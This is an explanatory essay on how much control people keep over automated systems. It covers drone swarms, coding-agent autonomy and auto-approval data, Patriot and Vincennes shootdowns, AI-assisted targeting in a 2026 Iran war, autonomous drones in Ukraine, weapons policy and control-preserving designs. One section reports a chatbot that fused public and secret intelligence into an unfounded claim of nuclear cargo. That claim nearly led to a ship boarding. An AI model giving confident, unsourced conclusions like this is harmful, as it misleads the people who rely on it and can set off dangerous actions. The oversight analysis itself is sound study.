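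### From single drones to areas and goals

Drone operators can save time by commanding many drones together. Sending each of 20 drones to its own waypoint takes ten minutes if each order takes 30 seconds. If the operator instead takes one minute to draw a box around a valley, and software divides the valley among the drones, she spends an average of three seconds per drone. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* describes this as spreading the interaction time of one command over many robots.

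She can go further and state only a goal, such as finding a missing hiker, and let the software choose where to look. She decides less at each step. With waypoints, she knows where every drone is going. With an area, she knows where the group is going, but not which drone will fly close to the cliffs. With a goal, she may not know which valley the drones will search first, or how thoroughly. A mistake also affects more drones, because a box drawn on the wrong side of the river sends all 20 to the wrong place.

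Operators can keep the lower levels of control while using the higher ones. The augmented-reality app in the study with eight robots let people command one robot, a team, or the environment. When they commanded the environment, the robots worked out who should do what. But an operator can correct a single drone only if she notices a problem with it, and she is less likely to notice if she has been following the whole swarm.

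### Software agents and the work they return

Software agents are easier to multiply than drones, and their users can often choose how closely to supervise them. In February 2026, Anthropic published data on how people use Claude Code, its programming agent. The typical turn, a stretch of work the agent does before returning to the user, lasted about 45 seconds, according to a summary by jc-aiwiki. But the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

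New users of Claude Code let it work without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, The Decoder reports, and this rose to more than 40% among users with at least 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more, about 9% of the time compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That could be better supervision, because an interruption usually means the user has noticed something. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's text reposted by The Greek Courier, notes that Claude Code required approval for every action by default, so automatic approval may also have risen because some users changed the setting to suit themselves as they got to know the tool.

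Anthropic has since changed that default on most of its plans, so the agent no longer asks about each action. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gives as one reason that users approved 97% of requests, which suggests that approval had become a habit. That is plausible, since a separate Anthropic study found that people spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

But the approval rate alone can't show whether people were paying attention. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, and the user refuses 30. Those 30 may include all ten dangerous requests or none. Anthropic's stronger evidence is that the new mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure the company tested. Anthropic sells the product and chose the measures, but the result is believable because people are poor at detecting errors in work that is usually right.

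Longer turns raise neglect time, but they also leave more work to review. If a turn lasts 45 seconds and the user needs another 45 to read the result and reply, she can run two agents. If turns last 45 minutes and she still spends 45 seconds on each, the formula gives 61 agents, but nobody can check 45 minutes of an agent's programming in 45 seconds. If checking instead takes a third as long as the agent's turn, NT/IT is always 3, and she can run four agents however long their turns are. To run more, she must find a quicker way to check or check less of the work, and the formula gives a higher number either way.

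More capable agents also have longer neglect times, because they need help less often. Suppose a researcher gives her agents ten tasks that would each take a person three hours. If the agents can complete two unaided, she has to help with or give up on the other eight. If better agents can complete four, that number falls to six.

The amount to review doesn't fall in the same way. The ten tasks would take a person 30 hours, and the researcher doesn't know which results are sound, so she has to check every result the agents report as finished. The better agents produce twice as many sound results, and she saw none of that work being done. She can save some effort by checking most closely the types of task the agents have often failed at.

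### Does commanding from higher up preserve control?

Armies have long had to direct more people than a commander can watch. Many Western forces use "mission command", in which a leader states the purpose, acceptable risk and desired outcome, and subordinates decide how to achieve it. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending this to machines. It argues that "meaningful human control" assumes machines with little autonomy and a person who manages every detail, and that as machines become more capable, people should command them by intent instead.

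The San Francisco blackout gives this view some support. Answering the cars one at a time failed, but one decision suspended service across the whole fleet. Someone who isn't answering hundreds of small questions also has time to think about decisions that affect every car.

But mission command relies on subordinates who share the commander's understanding. A soldier searching for a lost hiker would stop for an injured climber without an order, because he knows what a rescue is for. A drone would stop only if someone had anticipated that situation. Hepworth and colleagues themselves say that several principles of mission command apply to machines only in some contexts.

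Lou and colleagues argue that a person who approves a software agent's goal has not approved its steps, because the agent chooses and revises them as it works. Frequent updates won't always help, because they may amplify a misunderstanding between the person and the agent instead of correcting it. This argument is theoretical, like the case for command by intent, and neither paper reports a test with people supervising real machines.

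A person who gives higher-level commands keeps control over whatever she thought to specify, but has less control over everything else. How much that matters depends on whether she can still direct a single machine in time. Suspending Waymo's service didn't clear the streets at once, and reports of trouble to San Francisco peaked after the suspension, between 6 and 8 p.m. The ambulance crew needed someone to move one particular car. The problem will grow if a factory comes to operate hundreds of humanoid robots, as *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) suggests it may. The paper lists accountable human oversight among the problems still to solve.

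California's new rules for driverless vehicles cover both levels, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Emergency officials can declare an area off limits, and companies must direct their fleets to leave it within two minutes. Companies must also give first responders a two-way link and respond within 30 seconds. China long required about one remote operator for every three cars but has since relaxed the rule, Human Progress reports. A company could meet a fixed ratio and still keep an ambulance waiting when many of its cars need help at once, but a wait of more than 30 seconds would break a rule like California's.

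## How much control do people have over weapons that select and attack targets?

A commander who sends a swarm to search a valley lets each drone choose its own path. If the drones are armed, she may also let them choose what to attack. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, covers systems that can select and engage targets without an operator's help once someone has activated them, as DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) explains. People can control such weapons at three moments, and the human limit that matters most is different at each one.

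| Moment | What people can decide | What limits them most |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | The type of target, the area and the duration | Foresight, and the quality of their information |
| At the decision to fire | Whether to approve, veto or wait | Time, and evidence that doesn't come from the machine |
| After launch | Whether to abort or redirect | Noticing the mistake, and having a link to the weapon |

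Before launch, the commander may have hours to think. Suppose she sends a drone to patrol 100 square kilometres for two hours and attack mobile radars. A civilian truck that the software would mistake for a radar drives through the area once every ten hours on average, so the drone will meet one on about one patrol in five. If she halves both the area and the time, that falls to one in 20. These limits work even if nobody watches the drone, but she can set them sensibly only if she knows about the trucks.

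A person deciding whether to fire faces the same difficulties as the operator at the air-defence console, who has three seconds to decide but needs four to call up the evidence. If firing was a mistake, someone must discover this after launch and get an order to the weapon before it hits. There is almost no time to do this when a missile flies for 15 seconds. An hour-long flight leaves plenty of time, but someone still has to find a reason to recall the missile.

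### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the three people on board.

The first was a British Tornado bomber, on 23 March. Britain's Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry in 2004. The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when the battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The software used broad criteria to cover many such missiles from around the world, and the Tornado's descent matched them. The battery's crew interrogated the aircraft's transponder and got no reply, so they fired.

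According to the inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide, but *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, gives less than ten seconds from detection to impact. The inquiry's figure deserves more weight because it comes from the official investigation. A minute wasn't enough for the crew, even though it is 20 times as long as the console operator has.

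The crew had little to check the software against. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they couldn't see the wider airspace, which would have helped them recognise a returning bomber. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats, not false alarms. The inquiry also found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

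On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes this in *Army of None* (2018). The system was tracking what looked like a ballistic missile, but the track was false, probably because of interference between radars. An officer ordered the launchers from standby to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the battery fired at once because it was in automatic mode, in which ready launchers fire at whatever the software has classified as a threat.

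The crew in the Tornado case wrongly decided to fire, whereas in the second case nobody decided to fire. The officer had misunderstood the operating mode, much like the pilots who thought their automatic throttle was still controlling the speed.

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. It described the system's operation as largely automatic, said the army had trained operators to trust the software, and recommended giving them more involvement and control. Such a system suits a heavy missile attack, but by the board's count, the Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. Operators should therefore have been much more suspicious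 of the software's missile reports than their training encouraged them to be.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot for the US Army over several decades, studied the shootdowns and returned to them in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He blames what he calls undisciplined automation, meaning that the army turned operators from controllers into supervisors without considering whether people could do the new job or preparing them for it. Tests before the war had shown that the software could misclassify aircraft, but crews trusted it uncritically. Hawley wanted the army to reconsider both the automation and the training, because people are poor at monitoring a machine when they rarely have to intervene.

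*Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen* (Hayhurst, Covas-Smith and Harris, 2025) concludes that too much trust turned a weapon with a human in the loop into an autonomous one in practice. This describes the Tornado case fairly, except that the crew did check for a transponder signal. The lack of one seemed to confirm the software's classification, but a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder sends no signal either.

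### The USS Vincennes

People can also make mistakes when a machine gives them correct information. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar, computers and missiles. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked as designed. Its recordings showed an airliner climbing steadily after take-off, but members of the crew told the captain that it was a descending fighter.

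The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and the captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning that the aircraft might be a threat and deciding to fire. Aegis displayed the aircraft's altitude as a number but did not directly show whether it was rising or falling, so the crew had to compare readings over time. The investigation concluded that stress and unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major role, with the crew misreading the evidence to fit the attack they expected.

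If the software had controlled the engagement and required a descending target before firing, the airliner might have survived. But the Patriot's software made the opposite mistake 15 years later, so this case doesn't show that the software should have been in charge.

In 1983, a Soviet early-warning computer reported American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, correctly judged it a false alarm and didn't report an attack to his superiors. Keating (2026) says in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that Petrov is presumably the kind of person people have in mind when they ask for a human in the loop.

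In all three cases, the Patriots and the *Vincennes* shot down friendly or civilian aircraft, so an uncluttered sky is not enough to make either people or machines reliable. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a former US Army Ranger takes the common view that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered places such as the open ocean and structured airspace, but not in close ground combat, where a soldier has to infer what people intend. He misjudged a target himself in Afghanistan in 2009, when his snipers, his machine-gun team and radio intercepts all pointed to the same enemy position. He authorised fire, and it wounded two Rangers. His argument about ground combat is persuasive, but the Patriots and the *Vincennes* made their mistakes in the kind of setting he considers easier.

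### A thousand targets in a day

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. American forces used the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir that combines intelligence and helps staff find and choose targets. Air Force Times, citing The Washington Post, reports that in the first 24 hours the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates and enabled the US to hit more than 1,000 targets.

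At that rate, the military struck a target every 86 seconds. If k teams review targets in parallel, the time each team has for one target is

86,400 × k / 1,000 ≈ 86k seconds

A single team reviewing every target would have 86 seconds for each. Twenty teams working in parallel would have 29 minutes per target, and 60 would have nearly an hour and a half. The pace doesn't by itself prove that reviews were hasty. Staff may also have approved many of the targets in the weeks before the war, when they had more time. The 86-second pace matters more the sooner targets are struck after being chosen.

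In 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers in Gaza often spent about 20 seconds reviewing each person that a system called Lavender had marked as a target. Keating, summarising the magazine's findings, says the officers often acted as a "rubber stamp" although the system was wrong as much as 10% of the time. An officer can read the summary of a file in 20 seconds, but can't investigate the person.

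### The strike on the Minab school

On the first day of the Iran war, an American Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in the city of Minab. Casualty figures differ, partly because one source counts only children and the others count everyone killed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, estimates that 120 children died. Keating reports more than 150 dead, and Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* reports at least 175, with both saying most were children. All three could be roughly right if between 30 and 55 adults also died.

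Press accounts agree that the targeting information was out of date. Sources who had heard the investigation's preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had created coordinates from intelligence that did not show the school. The Los Angeles Times named two failures, a missed note from an intelligence analyst and computer systems that didn't share information. This suggests that the information the reviewers needed had been recorded.

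Defense One (2026) infers that the military was acquiring targets faster than it could verify them. That may be true, but a reviewer with more time who consulted the same outdated records would probably have approved the strike too. More time would have helped only if she had used it to check other sources, such as recent satellite images. Controllers can redirect newer Tomahawks in flight, but that wouldn't have helped if nobody knew the target was a school.

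The role of AI in targeting the school is not established. Maven was used in the wider campaign, but that doesn't show that it proposed the school as a target or ranked it above others. It is also unclear whether a person checked the coordinates. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that humans always make the final decision on targets, according to The Truth International's *US confirms AI tools used in Iran war*. This describes nominal control, since a human could have approved a list that included the school.

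Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Keating, citing Bloomberg, says the company responded by upgrading the system to review the underlying intelligence again before making recommendations. That would address stale records whether or not Maven caused the mistake. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web (June 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, Newsweek reported that month in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

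### A false report about a Chinese ship

During the same war, the US military nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises CNN's account, which relies on four people familiar with the episode. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo list. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with secret intercepts and answered that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this answer into a standard report, which circulated within the military.

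Aircraft were already airborne and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation. One of CNN's sources said the episode "almost started a war." CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying.

The report's familiar format hid how the analyst had reached the conclusion, so a reader could reasonably assume that someone had weighed the sources. Reaction time was not the problem, because a ship moves slowly and a boarding takes preparation. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts have always failed to explain where their information comes from, and that AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of the sources.

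People did have effective control here. They prevented the boarding because somebody went back to the evidence before the outcome was final. It is hard to know how often that happens, because a report that nobody questions makes the news only if something goes visibly wrong.

### Drones without a link

In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot. A drone that can find its own target can still attack, but nobody can call it off. *AI Is Killing Autonomously* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes two such attacks, citing reports by New Scientist and The New York Times.

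The first took place near Bakhmut in about 2024, when ten Ukrainian drones attacked a field and killed at least two soldiers. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets. He described the expected result in the chosen area: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." The operators chose the area within which the drones' software selected people to attack. This method would be reckless in a village, but whether it gave the operators enough control here depends on what they knew about who was in the field.

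The second was in the Zaporizhzhia region in July 2026. Russian operators had programmed a drone to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. A forensic analysis found that the drone had no link to an operator in flight and steered itself with a commercial Nvidia chip. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people taking shelter, killing three civilians.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended those deaths, since the operators had selected a category of target rather than a specific victim. But the drone seems to have killed these people by hitting a building on its way, not by selecting them as targets. A human pilot might have steered around the building, or might also have hit it. The operators could have reduced the risk before launch by choosing another route or a target further from shelter, but they had no control over the drone once it had taken off.

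The two attacks show that requiring a human to make the decision to fire would rule out a kind of weapon that armies already use, though they don't show how common such drones are. Armies use these drones because they can attack when an operator can't communicate with them.

### Would five seconds be enough?

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. The group says human judgement becomes "presumptively unreliable" in many situations when there is less time than that. Commanders could waive the rule for operational need.

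The group bases the lower limit mainly on studies of drivers taking back control of automated cars. It says drivers need at least about three seconds to build even a minimal awareness of their surroundings, and gain little after about seven. It bases the upper limit on research on telling friend from foe in combat, in which delays of about ten seconds in position updates made identification significantly worse. Five seconds falls between these limits.

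The driving studies give this some support, since most people can learn roughly how many cars are around them in five seconds. But they need much longer to judge how those cars are moving, and deciding whether an aircraft is attacking is closer to that kind of judgement. The drivers also had the whole scene in front of them, whereas the air-defence operator would have to call up the second screen and would then have one second left to read the evidence, conclude that the software is wrong and press the button.

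The upper limit is weaker, because waiting ten seconds to decide is different from using a map that is ten seconds out of date. If the display stays live, the operator has newer information after waiting. The risk is that the target moves or shoots first.

Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that China or Russia could gain an advantage by fielding weapons without a delay. The size of that advantage depends on the target. During a five-second delay, an attack boat at 40 knots covers about 100 metres, which rarely matters if the missile can follow it. A fighter flying at 300 metres a second covers a kilometre and a half, and may have fired by then. The waiver covers targets like the fighter, but a commander at war could claim operational need for almost any target, and would have a reason to if the enemy's weapons had no delay.

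The group also exempts systems that shoot down incoming munitions, such as rockets and mortar shells, because these arrive too fast to wait for a human decision. But limiting the exemption to munitions can't protect other aircraft if the software decides what counts as a munition. In the Patriot cases, the software had classified both friendly aircraft as incoming missiles.

| Case | Time people had | What they lacked | Effect of a five-second minimum |
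|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | About a minute | A wider picture of the airspace | Probably exempt |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Almost none once the launchers were ready | Knowledge of what their order would do | Probably exempt |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | 3 minutes 40 seconds | A correct reading of the altitude | None; they had longer |
| Minab, 2026 | Not public | Current information about the building | Probably none |
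| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | None after launch | A link to the drone | None; nobody was there to use it |

A forced pause might have done the most good in the F/A-18 case, if the rule had covered it, because the crew would have had a moment to see that the battery was about to fire. A longer pause might also have saved the Tornado, by giving the software time to reclassify it rather than giving the crew time to think. Americans for Responsible Innovation presents five seconds as a minimum that commanders could add to, and doesn't claim that it would have prevented the Tornado's loss. That minimum would impose little burden and rule out some sham approvals, but an approval that takes six seconds could still be a sham.

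### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't specify how many seconds that judgment should take or require a person to approve each attack. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition.

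One argument for leaving "appropriate judgement" undefined is that the right amount of human involvement in shooting down a mortar shell differs from the right amount in bombing a building, so a single rule would fit one of them badly. The disadvantage is that an officer who glances at a recommendation and approves it can claim to have used appropriate judgement, and so can one who switched the weapon to automatic an hour earlier.

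The directive has firmer requirements too. US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that the directive's procedures make sure weapons work as intended, operate within a limited area and can be stopped. Senior officials must also review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. However, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed this review. The deputy defence secretary can also waive most of it for urgent military need. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report any waiver within 30 days and explain it, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws.

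These rules are under revision. In a memorandum signed on 5 June 2026, President Trump told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains that this puts the directive on a fixed schedule for the first time, to keep up with AI. Gallego worried that a rapid rewrite could shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to use their judgement. The Pentagon is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that an internal memo in December set near-term deadlines for it.

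The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make the phrase more concrete in its June draft of the annual defence bill. The draft would require systems to let people supervise them and intervene, fall back to manual control if they fail, give controllers adequate data, and record how they selected targets. It would also require the Pentagon to record failures and near misses. The committee still endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

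The Tornado crew most needed the draft's requirement for adequate data. The requirement for a means of intervention would be harder to meet in eastern Ukraine, where an enemy is trying to cut the link.

### What the United Nations experts agreed

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms judged to be indiscriminate or excessively injurious. Their expert group adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its main elements grew out of a shared draft, and the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version of that December, sets out measures that fit the three moments of control. (GGE on LAWS is the group's abbreviation.)

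| Moment | What the December 2025 draft said states should do |
|---|---|
| Before launch | Limit the types of target, duration, area and number of attacks; keep the system from significantly changing its own mission without a human |
| At the decision to fire | Have a human assess the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command |
| After launch | Make sure people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself |

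The measures before launch are the most detailed, and people can carry them out at human speed. The measure after launch is loose enough that a drone with no communications link could satisfy it with a timer that destroys the drone after 20 minutes. The timer would limit the damage, but no one could use it to correct a mistake before then.

The draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". On the last day of the talks, Human Rights Watch (2026) asked for the word "human" to apply to both judgement and control. The wording matters because software can also control a weapon. When the group's chairman presented the adopted report a week later, he spoke of "control and human judgment", according to the United Nations' transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced important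 changes at the last minute.

The group also had to decide what counts as an autonomous weapon. Its chairman explained, in a United Nations transcript of the final day, that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A commander can choose a particular enemy formation for the weapon to attack, or can give the weapon a category, such as tanks, and let it determine which objects to attack. The second case falls within the definition. The case of the propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia would be closer to the first if the operators had chosen those particular tanks, and to the second if they had only told the drone what a propane tank looks like.

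Before joining the consensus, Türkiye stated for the record that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and don't require constant, direct human control at every phase. This interpretation is compatible with either strict or loose limits set before launch.

### The November conference

The states that belong to the convention met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the report. The convention works by consensus, so opposition from powers including the United States and Russia prevented them from authorising negotiations on a binding treaty. JURIST, a legal news service, reports that they instead told the expert group to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. They will decide whether the instrument is legally binding only after it is drafted.

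| | Position on human control | Position on a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) | Binding rules must preserve "meaningful human control" | Negotiate now |
| United States | "Human control" is a new term that existing law doesn't require | Prefers voluntary norms |
| Russia | Human control matters, but each state should choose its form | Existing law is enough |
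| Austria, Brazil, Mexico and others | Humans must always remain in control | A binding protocol |

Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* (2025) records that the US objected to terms such as "meaningful human control" partly because states understand them differently. The US argued that the group should spell out specific measures instead. Philosophers' disputes over meaningful human control support this point. But the Pentagon's own phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is also vague, so the objection supports adopting precise rules rather than the American phrase.

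Russia told the September meeting that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians and that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions. A machine might have done better than the crew of the *Vincennes*. But if each state chooses the form of human control, one could count a pre-set target list as control while another could require a person to approve every shot. Russia's position offers no way to tell whether either is enough.

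The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls for two further limits. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people, partly because the ICRC doubts that a machine could avoid attacking soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It would also restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. These stay military, whereas a civilian bus might carry troops in the morning and ordinary passengers by the afternoon.

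This second limit requires less foresight from the commander than most rules do, because she doesn't have to predict how people will use an object after launch. It would not have saved the Tornado, a military aircraft that the software misidentified as a missile. Earlier drafts included the limit, but negotiators had removed it by July 2026.

JURIST lists Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as leaders of the push for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 of the convention's 128 members as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the new mandate a "significant step forward", but the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty. Drafting will end in 2028 at the earliest, and until it does, each army will largely decide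 for itself how much its people must know, and how much time they must have, before one of these weapons attacks.

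## Which designs leave people with more control?

Treaties and directives can require human control, but whether an operator can use her authority depends largely on how engineers build the machine. Some designs keep her involved throughout, so she has less to catch up on when something goes wrong. Others protect people without anyone having to react quickly.

### Shared control

A driver who takes over from an automated car has to find the wheel and work out what the traffic is doing. Shared control avoids this handover because the driver and the machine steer together all the time. In the haptic (touch-based) version, the driver keeps her hands on the steering wheel while a motor turns it towards the angle the software has calculated. The wheel's position steers the car, so the driver and the motor both affect where it goes, and she can feel the software's corrections. Abbink, Mulder and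 Boer, who set out the approach in *Haptic shared control* (2012), wanted authority to shift smoothly between driver and machine instead of through an on-off switch.

In a simple model, the driver's arms and the motor are two springs, each pulling the wheel towards its own angle:

wheel angle = (k_d θ_d + k_m θ_m) / (k_d + k_m)

Here θ_d is the driver's intended angle, θ_m is the software's target angle, and k_d and k_m are the stiffnesses of her arms and the motor. Suppose the software misclassifies a strip of repaired tarmac as a lane marking and steers toward 10 degrees left, while she steers toward 10 degrees right. If her arms are three times as stiff as the motor, the wheel settles at 5 degrees right. If she tenses them until they are nine times as stiff, it moves to 8 degrees right.

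When a driver shares the steering with a motor, she can take more control by gripping the wheel harder, without finding a button or knowing what has gone wrong. But she also gives up control when she relaxes, perhaps without meaning to. A strong motor will keep an inattentive driver in her lane but will be harder to overrule, so designers limit its force to what a driver can overpower.

In *Sharing Control With Haptics* (2012), Mulder, Abbink and Boer had 42 people drive round curves in a simulator. Compared with driving by hand, shared control reduced the largest sideways error by 11% and the number of steering reversals by 16%. Full automation reduced the error by 35%, but drivers only watched, whereas shared control kept them involved.

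Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter (2015) compared continuous steering guidance with guidance that acted only when the car was more than half a metre off centre. Both kinds prevented large errors. The 32 drivers stayed closer to the centre with continuous guidance, but the varying force they put on the wheel suggested that they were sometimes working against the motor. When the researchers switched the guidance off without warning near the end of each drive, steering got worse for a short time after continuous guidance but not after the other kind. Guidance that acts only near the edge of the lane therefore looks safer for a driver who may suddenly have to steer alone. However, the experiment didn't test guidance that pulls firmly the wrong way, which is harder to handle than guidance that disappears.

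### Adaptive automation

Adaptive automation moves whole tasks between person and machine as conditions change. It is meant to prevent both overload and the complacency that develops when a machine does a job for too long.

| What triggers the change | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An event | An engine fails, and the computer takes over navigation | Designers have to foresee the event |
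| The person's state | Her heart rate or brain activity suggests overload | The signals are indirect |
| Her performance | She misses two alarms in a minute | Help comes after she has begun to fail |
| Her own request | She presses a key to hand over a task | She has to notice that she needs help |

Researchers call the last kind adaptable automation. In *Teaming With Technology*, Johnson (2025) combined 35 studies that compared adaptive or adaptable systems with fixed automation or manual work. Workload improved by about 0.50 standard deviations, performance by 0.35, and safety-related measures, such as noticing critical events, by 0.30. Triggers based on the person's state gave the largest gains, and those based on performance gave the smallest. Some operators found performance triggers stressful because the machine stepped in whenever they faltered.

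Johnson doesn't list the 35 studies and gives only approximate averages, so other researchers can't check those averages. The reduction in workload is believable because nearly every study that measured workload found it. The safety result is weaker, since its confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 0.55.

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested whether occasional manual work reduces complacency, using the same kind of flight simulation as the 1993 study of complacency. For the first 40 minutes, participants missed most of the failures of the system that monitored the engine. Some of them then monitored the engine themselves for ten minutes. When the automation resumed, they caught significantly more of its failures than participants who had no manual period. Temporarily returning a task to people can therefore help them catch failures, even when the machine could have kept doing the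 task.

Frequent handoffs between a person and a computer can leave the person unsure which tasks are hers. Suppose a computer takes over the fuel system when the operator's workload score rises above 70. Her score then drops to 60, so the computer gives the task back, which raises the score above 70 again. The task could move back and forth every few seconds. Engineers can prevent this with hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for the two handoffs, such as taking the task above 70 and returning it only below 50.

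Hysteresis makes the changes less frequent but doesn't alert the operator when one occurs. Johnson recommends showing the current mode and the reason for each change, and making the change easy to override. A designer could also let the computer take a task at once but return it only when the operator accepts. That would prevent unnoticed returns, but it would give her one more request to answer.

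### Transparency displays

A supervisor often can't tell what a machine is trying to do until after it acts. In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a remedy called situation awareness-based agent transparency, which applies Endsley's three levels of awareness to the machine.

| Level | What the display shows | A delivery drone's display |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the machine is doing | Flying round the north side of the harbour |
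| 2 | Why | Wind on the south side is above the safe limit |
| 3 | What it expects next, and how uncertain this is | Arrival with 12% battery; a one-in-five chance of landing early |

Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen (2017) tested such displays on 60 people who monitored a robot while also looking out for threats. With the higher levels, people knew more about what the robot was doing and trusted it more, and their workload didn't measurably rise. Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) gave people software that recommended plans for several unmanned vehicles and was wrong in three of every eight missions. People made better decisions about whether to follow a recommendation when the software showed its reasoning and predictions, and they took no longer to decide.

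More information isn't always better. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016) had people supervise a convoy while software suggested route changes. People accepted fewer bad suggestions when they could see the software's reasoning, but also showing them the age of each report removed the benefit. Puscas warns in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) that displays meant to explain AI can complicate the operator's job enough to weaken her control.

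Explanations also take time to read. At four words a second, a 40-word explanation takes ten seconds, but the air-defence operator has only three. If the display showed "no transponder reply" instead of "hostile", she could read it in less than a second. She would then know to ask whether the transponder was broken, though she would still have to work that out.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

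Fitts and colleagues wanted machines to monitor people instead of the reverse, and some fighter aircraft now have a system that does this. Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, absorbed in a target, or unconscious after a hard turn. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to US Air Force statistics in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. Lockheed Martin developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA, and the F-16 has carried it since 2014.

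The software continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. It intervenes only when the path would touch the terrain, by rolling the wings level and pulling up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity). The pilot can override it.

Because it doesn't need time to react, the software can wait much longer than a pilot could. In a dive at angle γ and speed v, a pull-up at n g uses roughly this much height:

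height lost ≈ v²(1 − cos γ) / (g(n − 1))

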